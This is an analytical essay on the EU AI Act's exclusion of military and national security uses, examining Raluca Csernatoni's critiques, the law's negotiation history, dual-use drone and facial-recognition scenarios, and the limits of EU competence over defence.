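# Raluca Csernatoni on the EU AI Act and its exclusion of military and national security uses

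## What the AI Act regulates and which military and security uses it excludes

Raluca Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, a foreign-policy think tank in Brussels, and writes on European security, defence and new technologies. Since the last stage of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, she has criticised the law for excluding military and national security uses of AI, and she has proposed ways to govern them at European level.

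The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It is mostly product law, setting out what a company or public body must do before it sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A public authority that develops and uses its own system is both a provider and a deployer.

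### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) describe four tiers. The top tier covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices.

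The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A company may sell such a system only after it has set up risk management, checked the quality of the training data, written technical documentation, built in logging and human oversight, reached a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and put the system through a conformity assessment. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, as in robot-assisted surgery. The third tier carries only a duty of openness, which means people must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot. Other systems, such as spam filters, face no duties under the tiers, though their makers may sign up to a voluntary code.

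The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. A system is the usable product built around a trained model, with an interface and a purpose. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Two annexes specify what the documentation must contain.

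Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate further models on other criteria.

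In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The recitals of the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisory bodies.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (models already on the market: 2 August 2027) |
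| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (generators of synthetic content already on the market must label their output by 2 December 2026) |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

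In December 2026, the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk rules do not. Banks got more time for their high-risk systems but had to disclose chatbots to customers from August (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Enforcement of the rules that do apply has been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

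### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) excludes certain AI systems from the Act, so none of the Act's conditions apply to them. The law-enforcement exceptions, by contrast, are permissions within the Act. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for certain victims or suspects, but only with prior authorisation and under other conditions that the Act sets.

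The AI Act's paragraph on military and national security exclusions has three parts. The first leaves areas outside EU law and the member states' powers over national security unaffected. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third extends this exclusion to some systems outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the paragraph's wording.

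The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a dual-use system, which its provider offers for defence and also for a civilian or policing purpose, stays within the Act. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so these documents largely determine whether a product qualifies for the exclusion. The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a system's use rather than to the system itself, so the Act can apply to one user of a piece of software and not to another.

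The phrase "with or without modification" covers civilian products used by militaries. If an army buys a commercial image-analysis program, its own military use of the program falls outside the Act, whether it uses the program as sold or pays a contractor to rebuild it.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on a system's purpose, not on who uses it. For example, the European Commission's guidelines say the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live biometric identification for intelligence gathering. But if an army switches a system to humanitarian work, the Act applies to it because the purpose has changed.

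The third part concerns the output of AI systems. Ordinarily the Act covers a foreign provider or deployer if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Article 2(3) removes that rule where the output is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that analyses satellite images with AI on servers outside Europe and sends the findings to a member state's defence ministry therefore has no obligations under the Act. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports a more alarming example from a jurist in the European Parliament's conservative EPP group, who said France could ask the Chinese government for satellite pictures and buy the data. The example holds only if an AI system has processed the pictures, since the Act does not regulate photographs as such.

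### Two justifications in recital 24

Recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but cannot override its articles. *Recital 24*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two separate arguments for the exclusion.

The recital bases the exclusion of military and defence uses on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves essential state functions to the member states, and on the special character of national defence policies and the common EU defence policy. According to the recital, public international law governs these fields and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The recital bases the exclusion of national security uses on the same treaty article, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and on the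 operational needs of security agencies and the existence of national rules.

The first argument relies on law that all the member states share, while the second relies on 27 separate bodies of national law, which may be strict or contain almost no rules. Even the shared law differs in kind from the AI Act, because the law of armed conflict places duties on states and on those who fight, whereas the AI Act places most of its duties on the firm that brings a product to market.

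*Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) on an early draft of the exclusion, challenged both arguments. ECNL asked where "military purposes" end, since EU missions include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and humanitarian rescue, and gave the hypothetical example of a force using face and emotion recognition on such a mission. The recital in the final Act partly resolves this by naming humanitarian purposes as a use that brings a system under the Act, but it leaves the status of peacekeeping unclear. On national security, ECNL argued that the treaty's reservation was irrelevant because the Act would not regulate security policy, only set minimum standards of accuracy and robustness for products. That describes the high-risk duties fairly but fits the bans less well, since a ban on live facial recognition would restrict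 what a security service may do.

### How national security came into the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, Slovenia chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Its compromise draft added national security to the exclusion, which then read "military or national security purposes", according to ECNL's comparison of the two versions.

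In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) traces the later formula, which covers both public and private actors, to a text the Council drafted in 2021 for the ePrivacy Regulation. She reads it as the governments' response to the Court of Justice, which had interpreted national security narrowly. In her account, the AI Act copied the formula almost word for word.

The member states' ambassadors settled the Council's position on 18 November 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the position exempted the military, the defence sector and national security, as a number of governments had wanted. Ministers formally adopted it on 6 December, according to European Sources Online's chronology. Parliament kept the Commission's military-only wording in the position it endorsed on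 14 June 2023. That September, EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article by ECNL, warned that governments could bring back banned systems by citing national security. The deal that negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 included the Council's broader exclusion, with the word "exclusively" in it. A Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

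Those journalists obtained more than 100 internal papers from the ambassadors' meetings, which document France's role. At the meeting of 18 November 2022, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France's position at a later meeting. The French government did not answer the journalists' questions.

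These minutes are good evidence that France defended the exclusion hard and had allies, but not that France invented it. The word "maintained" implies that a text already existed, and the Slovenian draft was by then about a year old. Much of the other French lobbying in the same papers concerned the law-enforcement exceptions. In November 2023, for example, France asked that police be allowed to search for people by visible signs of religion or political opinion. The journalists conclude that police may now freely watch demonstrations if they have national security concerns. This goes further than the European Commission's reading, under which the Act still covers police work against crime and threats to public security.

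### One drone system, three buyers

Suppose a company makes software that recognises people and vehicles in drone footage, and offers it only to an army. The exclusion applies in full, so neither the company nor the army has any duty under the Act, and even the bans do not bind them. International humanitarian law and national law still govern what the army does with the drones. If the company's brochure also advertised the software to police forces, it would be hard to argue that the software was "exclusively" for excluded purposes.

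If the company also sells the same software to border police, it becomes a dual-use product and the company must make it comply with the Act. Annex III lists detecting or identifying people for border control, so the software is high-risk and all the provider duties apply, from risk management to conformity assessment. The border police, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act relaxes some of these duties for law enforcement and border authorities, whose systems are registered in a non-public part of the EU database. Frontex, the EU's border agency, would be in the same position as a national force. The army may continue using its copies for military purposes.

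The European Union has postponed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. If the border police take delivery before then and the design does not change significantly, the amended timetable gives them and the company until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, the Act's bans are the main rules that bind them.

Vogiatzoglou concludes that suppliers to both markets will have to develop at least two systems, one compliant and one not. The Act does not require this, since an army can buy the compliant version. She also doubts that a separate product for national security would be profitable. If she is right, suppliers could apply the Act's standards to some military equipment for convenience, without any legal duty to do so.

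In the last variant, the software was built only for the army, which later lends it to civilian police, say to search for a suspect in a city. Under Recital 24, using the system outside the excluded purposes, even temporarily, brings it under the Act. Responsibility for compliance shifts to the body using the system for the new purpose, here the police, and the European Commission's guidelines add that this body must check compliance before it starts. The police may also become the system's provider under the Act, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. They would then be responsible for training data they have never seen and for documentation that the manufacturer had no duty to write.

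The bans apply to the borrowed system from its first flight. If the software matches faces to a database in real time over a public square, the police need a purpose that is among the few the Act allows, a national law that permits the use, and normally advance authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. They would be exempt from these requirements only if the operation served national security alone. Whoever decides what counts as national security rather than ordinary public security therefore has great influence over whether the rules apply.

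### Systems and models

The drone software is a system, but many military applications now start from a general-purpose model that also has civilian customers. The wording of the exclusion raises a problem for these models because the operative part of Article 2(3) covers only AI "systems". Two neighbouring paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on testing before release, cover "AI systems or AI models", as Osborne Clarke's text shows. The Act's first paragraph on scope also distinguishes between those who market systems and those who market general-purpose models. The legislators could evidently have included models in the military exclusion too. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers for the public, makes the same distinction. It exempts systems designed exclusively for military purposes and extends only the research exemption to models.

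A commercial model with some military customers is still on the civilian market, so its purpose is not exclusively military. Its provider must meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties, and its systemic-risk duties where they apply, regardless of who else buys the model. The Act does not cover a targeting or intelligence system that an army or its contractor builds on top of the model, so the provider must evaluate the model but the Act requires no one to assess that system.

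It is unclear whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company trains for a defence ministry and sells to no one else. Read literally, the military exclusion covers only AI systems, so the company would have to give the Commission technical documentation on the model. But the first part of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems, and it provides that the Act shall not "in any event" affect national powers over national security. A government would surely invoke this provision before letting the Commission, which has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, inspect such a model. That argument is strong for an intelligence service's model and somewhat weaker for an army's, because the provision mentions national security but not defence, although it also excludes anything outside the scope of EU law. The question may not arise if a ministry trains a model for itself,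 because the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

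## Csernatoni on the Act's design and negotiation, 2023 to March 2024

Csernatoni wrote two long papers on European AI policy before the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024. *Weaponizing Innovation?* (2023) is about the military AI that the EU funds. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out a week before the vote, covers the Act and the politics around it.

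### EU money for military AI

The 2023 paper covers the EU's defence research programmes in turn: a pilot project, which Csernatoni discusses together with drone swarms, then the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme and the European Defence Fund. It also covers the European Defence Agency, through which member states cooperate on military equipment.

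The programmes' budgets grew from €90 million for the preparatory action (2017 to 2019) to €500 million for the industrial programme (2019 and 2020) and €8 billion for the Fund (2021 to 2027), according to *Fanning the Flames*, a report by TNI, a research group critical of the arms industry. Projects devoted to AI received a small part of this. The Commission chose four from the Fund's 2021 calls, worth about €25.5 million together, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. They included work on cyber defence, language software and image analysis, and one used pictures from Sentinel, the EU's civilian earth-observation satellites.

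Csernatoni has two complaints about this spending. The first is that the EU has no strategic vision that sets out its position on military AI and how to research, develop and field it responsibly, so the projects may never form a coherent whole. In a June 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, she was still asking what the EU's turn to defence technology is for. The second is that routinely building AI into security and defence makes a "geopolitical and militaristic imaginary of innovation" (a shared picture of what technology is for) seem legitimate, and this might not fit the trustworthy, human-centred AI that the EU promotes elsewhere. A good strategy document would answer the first complaint but not necessarily the second, which is about whether the EU should fund some of this work at all.

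### Technopolitics and the two narratives

Csernatoni returns to the same worry in the March 2024 paper, where she calls it technopolitics. She uses the term to mean that power, economic interests, norms and stories about AI shape the technology, and that the technology changes them in turn. She argues that the people who fund, build and use AI put their own values into it, and that a few governments, companies and expert groups have much more say than anyone else. She cites Stanford University's count that industry produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three.

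Csernatoni describes two "narratives" about AI. In the narrative of AI power, AI is the key to military and economic strength, so an arms race between states looks unavoidable. In the narrative of AI disruption, radical change is certain, whether it ends in prosperity or in catastrophe. She grants that neither is entirely wrong, but objects that both make one future look inevitable and so narrow the choices politicians think they have.

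Csernatoni argues that the belief in an AI arms race matters more than who is winning it. Governments and companies that believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety research and regulation. Fear that China will catch up then weakens support for rules that could slow dangerous projects, and makes a global agreement harder to reach. She argues from incentives and gives no example of a company or ministry that cut safety work for this reason.

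She is also sceptical of technological sovereignty, the EU's own version of the power narrative, because EU investment in AI does not match it. US companies attracted $47.4 billion of private AI investment in 2022 and Chinese companies $13.4 billion. The Commission's monitoring service found that the United States spent nearly twice as much as the EU on AI research and related assets.

Csernatoni treats extinction risk as part of the narrative of disruption. Her example is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who in September 2023 quoted a statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Csernatoni asks for more concrete evidence of the risk and asks whom the idea serves, though she does not call the risk imaginary. She also cites a warning by Matt O'Shaughnessy, then her colleague at Carnegie,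 that hype over superintelligence could distract policymakers from more pressing harms.

### The case for stricter duties on the strongest models

Csernatoni accepts that knowing who benefits from a claim does not settle whether it is true, since she says that narratives have their effects "whether true or false". But this leaves open what a legislator should do if the warnings might be right.

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that companies were racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably safe, and that a loss of control could be irreversible. On this view, a government that waits for conclusive evidence of the danger may not get it until an accident has happened. They wanted governments to protect whistleblowers and to require developers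 to register the strongest models and report incidents. For exceptionally capable future models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

Who benefits is also less clear than Csernatoni implies. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, which fits her suspicion that powerful actors spread such ideas. But the duties that Bengio and Hinton's group proposed would fall on those companies, and in the EU negotiations a government that wanted to protect its AI firms resisted such duties.

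The two sides are closer on policy than Csernatoni's remarks on extinction suggest. She ends by describing AI as "still not fully understood or controlled" and says a détente in the race may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. She was writing when GPT-4 was possibly the most sophisticated language model. Models have become far more capable since, so anyone who takes up her call for evidence has to look at newer systems.

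### What she supports and doubts in the Act

Csernatoni supports the Act's method of sorting uses by risk, which she calls proactive and crucial for avoiding bad outcomes. She argues that Europe can both regulate AI and develop it, because clear rules can make people more willing to use the technology. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, complained that the December 2023 deal "largely departs from the sensible risk-based approach proposed by the Commission", according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

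Csernatoni's main doubt is whether the rules are future-proof. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not explicitly address generative AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and Parliament proposed very different ways of dealing with generative AI. Csernatoni adds that a system can become untrustworthy after it is sold, so someone has to keep managing its risks along the whole chain of suppliers and users.

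Events since then partly support her. By 2026 AI "nudification" apps had spread so widely that the European Union had to ban them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. A new ban requires new legislation, but other parts of the Act are easier to update. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or change the computing threshold for systemic risk by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time.

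She also doubts that the Act alone will set a world standard. EU legislators were counting on the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to regulate global markets on its own. Companies that want to sell in Europe adapt to its rules, and may then follow them elsewhere. Csernatoni expects parts of the Act to have this influence, but she points to many competing frameworks, including Chinese regulations, US guidance and a G7 code of conduct. She thinks the EU hurried partly because it feared losing its lead. She also thinks a global scheme would achieve little without China, but that including China would mean dealing with disputes over democracy and human rights.

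### France and the general-purpose models

In Csernatoni's account, France was the most reluctant government. It argued that parts of the Act would hold back Mistral AI, LightOn and Hugging Face, which she describes as French hopes for rivalling OpenAI and Google. The December 2023 deal set basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk.

France continued to object after the deal. It wanted more protection for trade secrets, less burdensome high-risk rules and the criteria for systemic risk reconsidered. On 2 February 2024, after Germany and Italy had lifted their reservations, France accepted the text but maintained its conditions.

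The paper does not describe how far apart the positions had been. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had jointly proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the makers of these models, initially without sanctions. The final compromise was much stricter than that, but fell well short of what Bengio and Hinton's group wanted, since it does not require companies to get a licence to train a model.

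Csernatoni presents France's motives as industrial and leaves out its parallel campaign to keep defence and national security outside the Act.

Csernatoni writes that civil society groups lack the time, money and expertise to take part in EU decisions on AI. An ECNL assessment from April 2024 also found legal barriers, according to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. For example, an organisation could complain on behalf of people harmed by a credit-scoring system, but not on behalf of protesters whom the police had put under biometric surveillance. Public authorities also do not have to consult outsiders when they assess how a system affects fundamental rights.

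### Late changes on facial recognition

Parliament had called for a full ban on live facial recognition in public places but, Csernatoni reports, gave way to countries such as France. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of Parliament, told Computer Weekly that the Council had weakened the list of bans in the final stages, and even after the last round of talks between the institutions. She still thought the law was worth having, because without it the EU would have had no way to hold the AI industry to account.

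Citing a January 2024 Politico article, Csernatoni also writes that "eleventh-hour adjustments" let the police run facial recognition on recorded footage without judicial approval. The law as adopted is stricter than her sentence suggests. Paragraph 10 of *Article 26*, as published online by the European Commission, requires police who search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Searches must be linked to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and police may not take a decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

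Her description is still partly right. The police do not always need a judge's authorisation, because an administrative authority can also give it if its decision is binding and a court can review it. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exception could cover an ordinary case in which the police want to identify an unknown person filmed committing a crime.

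Csernatoni describes these searches as aimed at people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, but Article 26(10) covers any criminal offence. The conditions for live facial recognition are tighter. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for express and specific authorisation of each use, and under the Act, police who start without it in an emergency must apply within 24 hours.

The safeguards for recorded footage do not apply yet because they are part of the postponed high-risk rules. For now, the main rules for the police are national law and the EU's separate directive on police data.

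### Fines, the code of practice and the AI Office

One figure in the paper is out of date. Csernatoni gives the fine for supplying incorrect information to the authorities as €7.5 million or 1.5 per cent of annual turnover, citing the Commission's announcement of the December deal. The final percentage is 1 per cent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For the same offence, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

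Csernatoni expected the code of practice for general-purpose models within nine months of the Act's entry into force, or by May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires signatories to assess the risk that humans lose control of a model, a concern she had wanted to demystify, as well as risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

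Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the law. According to the July 2026 amendments, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The European Union also removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity through an implementing act.

Csernatoni worried that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, would be short of resources, and wondered which countries would send it the most experts. She called it the first body in the world to enforce binding rules on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Chinese measures on generative AI she mentions in the same paper. Her worry about resources was reasonable. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to say that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate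 resources", and a recital states that it should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither provision sets a number of posts or a budget, and the new article does not change the normal budget procedure.

The same amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect business premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. National supervisors generally remain responsible for systems that police and border authorities provide.

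### The military exclusion and the Council of Europe's convention

The March 2024 paper discusses drones, the war in Ukraine and the European Defence Fund, but mentions the AI Act's exclusion of military uses once, in passing. A month earlier, Javadi and Creutz had focused on governing military AI in *The EU and military AI governance* (2024), and found the EU more hesitant about this than about governing civilian AI. Csernatoni took up the subject that July in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024), calling the lack of global rules a "perilous regulatory void".

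Csernatoni mentions the exclusion only once, when discussing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In early 2024, negotiators were still arguing over how the convention would treat national security and whether it would bind private companies, which the United States opposed. Csernatoni reports that the European Commission wanted the convention to exclude AI systems developed solely for national security, military and defence purposes, in line with the AI Act and France's position. She does not comment on whether that was wise.

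The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Under Article 3, matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether, whereas the AI Act excludes a system only if it serves defence "exclusively". A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. The Commission therefore got the clear exclusion it wanted for defence, but a more conditional one for national security.

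## Her case for European rules on military and dual-use AI, July 2024 to May 2025

The AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, excludes military uses. In July 2024, Csernatoni argued in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* that the EU should set standards for military AI at home and lead a coalition of states to do the same globally.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons would not be enough

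Diplomats at the UN have mostly discussed military AI in an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Csernatoni thinks this focus is too narrow. Armed forces can also use AI for logistics, training, forecasting, surveillance, cybersecurity and advice to commanders. A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most of these uses, and could also leave out software that only recommends targets. She cites Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza, which she says operate with little human oversight.

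She sees growing agreement that military AI should remain under meaningful human control, but no agreement on what that requires. The faster and more opaque a system is, the less able an officer is to judge whether the strike they formally approve is right.

Csernatoni is also concerned about "mission creep", in which armies adopt systems that companies designed for civilian tasks. She cites Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, both of which became important suppliers in the war in Ukraine. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still told customers not to develop or use weapons. Csernatoni cites this change too, but overstates it by saying that OpenAI also lifted its restrictions on weapons development.

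She finds mission creep more troubling than a possible extinction-level threat from AI because mission creep is already happening. That is a good reason to deal with it soon, but it does not show which danger is greater.

Technology also moves from armies into civilian life, as the journalist Besliu (2026) describes in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. The AI Act applies once someone puts a military system to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at that stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the makers collected the data and trained the model.

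### Two arguments against purely national rules

Csernatoni argues that the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses makes separate European and international rules urgent. She does not ask the EU to delete the exclusion, and she acknowledges that governments justify it by their sovereign right to protect national security. But she calls the case for leaving military AI to national governments alone "increasingly feeble", because the technology's effects cross borders and the European Defence Fund shows that member states can act together on defence.

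The first argument supports international coordination, but not necessarily by the EU. The effects of missiles and cyberattacks cross borders too, and states have usually dealt with such weapons through treaties that include their rivals. An EU law would not bind Russia, China or the United States.

The second argument has a larger gap, because the Fund shows that governments will pool money for defence research, but not that they have given the EU power over their armed forces. The EU finances defence through its economic powers. The Council of the European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025), which creates a programme to strengthen the defence industry, is based on treaty articles including those on the internal market and industry. The European Parliament (2025) relied on the articles on industry, research and regional cohesion in a text amending the Defence Fund and other spending programmes.

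Under these articles the EU can pay companies, coordinate production and remove barriers to trade in defence goods, but it cannot tell an army when an officer must approve a strike. Common rules on that would fall under the EU's foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide unanimously, the EU cannot pass ordinary legislation and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction.

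A weaker version of her argument holds up, since the EU can attach conditions to its own money, but those conditions have limited reach. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track the AI systems it has funded once a project ends.

Csernatoni concedes that security and defence "are not EU competencies", so much of what she asks for is diplomacy. She lists three initiatives from 2023: a summit on responsible military AI hosted by the Netherlands with South Korea, a US political declaration, and a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. None of them is binding, and she considers their norms watered down or abstract. She wants the EU to build on them and to adopt a strategy for prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons.

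### The case for the exclusion

Defenders of the exclusion start from the treaty argument in recital 24. Finabel (2026), a body through which European land forces cooperate, considers that argument sound. On this view, the national parliaments that send soldiers to war and answer to voters for it should also decide what software those soldiers use.

Secrecy is another reason for excluding military AI. The provider of a high-risk system must document its accuracy and limits and show the documents to the authorities on request. For a targeting system, those documents could help an enemy by revealing which vehicles it fails to recognise and in what weather. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) observes that the opacity of AI models and their potential military impact already encourage secrecy. But the AI Act accommodates confidential police systems by having them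 registered in a non-public database. Secrecy is therefore a stronger argument for specially cleared supervisors than for no common rules.

Defenders can also cite existing law. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever technology they use. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds all EU members, also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory".

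This weakens Csernatoni's description of a regulatory void, but does not refute it. Each state carries out its own weapons reviews and need not publish them. The duty to review covers weapons and methods of warfare, so it is unclear how far it applies to the forecasting, surveillance and planning software that she wants to bring into the debate.

### Mass surveillance at protests and borders

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, published in May 2025, Csernatoni criticised the EU's wider retreat from digital regulation. The Commission had just dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. She presented the exclusion as an earlier concession to lobbying that ended up "effectively permitting" governments to use AI for mass surveillance of crowds, including at demonstrations and borders. She added that the exemptions extend to private companies,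 and potentially to foreign countries, that supply AI to the police.

Her source is The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit that summarised the investigation by Maggiore and colleagues. All three accounts mix the exclusion with the law-enforcement exceptions. The Act does not exempt a company because it supplies the police. In the same passage, Csernatoni mentions Parliament's failure to get a near-total ban on live facial recognition, which also concerns the exceptions rather than the exclusion.

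| Use of facial recognition | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Police scan a protest live to find a suspect | Yes. The Act bans this except for a few purposes, normally with prior authorisation |
| Border police identify people at a crossing | Yes. The use is high-risk, with most duties starting in December 2027 |
| A company sells one system to police and to an intelligence service | Yes. The company must make the system comply |
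| An intelligence service, or its contractor, scans a crowd solely for national security | No. Other laws may still apply |

Only the last case fits her claim. The word "exclusively" means the Act still covers ordinary policing, and the European Commission states in its guidelines on banned practices that the Act also covers Europol and Frontex.

A government could still call a protest a national security matter, but the Court of Justice has made that harder. It distinguishes a threat to national security, which must be genuine and at least foreseeable, from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. A march that might turn violent would normally fall into the second category, which is a matter for the police.

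Vogiatzoglou doubts the distinction will work reliably. EU law defines the two kinds of security in similar terms, terrorism can belong to both, and a company selling a system cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face. She cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments used spyware against people's phones, as a precedent for invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

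EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a guest article by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, distinguishes the exclusion from the police exceptions but reaches a conclusion close to Csernatoni's. The group warns that authorities could cite national security to use AI surveillance at a protest and avoid the stricter rules for police. Even the possibility of this might deter people from attending. The group wants Slovenia to define narrowly when AI use counts as national security and to list all public-sector AI systems, including those for national security, in a public register.

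"Permitting" is also too strong a word, because a use outside the AI Act can still be illegal under other laws. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker, a critic of government algorithms, made this objection to Maggiore and colleagues, pointing to national and constitutional laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state and does not exempt national security. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces it, gives governments more latitude on national security but has held that they cannot stretch the term "beyond its natural meaning".

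EU data-protection law also covers some of these systems. Its two main laws exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law limits this exclusion to purely governmental processing. She concludes that EU data-protection law applies when an intelligence service analyses data that an internet provider or the police first collected.

But these laws mostly work after the fact. The AI Act requires checks before anyone uses a high-risk system, whereas someone who relies on human rights law usually has to discover the surveillance and then go to court. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that the people affected are often vulnerable and unlikely to complain. Csernatoni is therefore right that a safeguard is missing, but it would be wrong to read her claim as meaning that governments may now watch any protest they like.

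### The La Quadrature du Net ruling

In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on whether governments could avoid EU law by invoking national security. The cases, *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International*, concerned laws in France, Belgium and the United Kingdom that made telecoms companies store data on their customers' communications and locations, or pass the data to security agencies. Several governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications did not apply, because the treaties make national security their sole responsibility.

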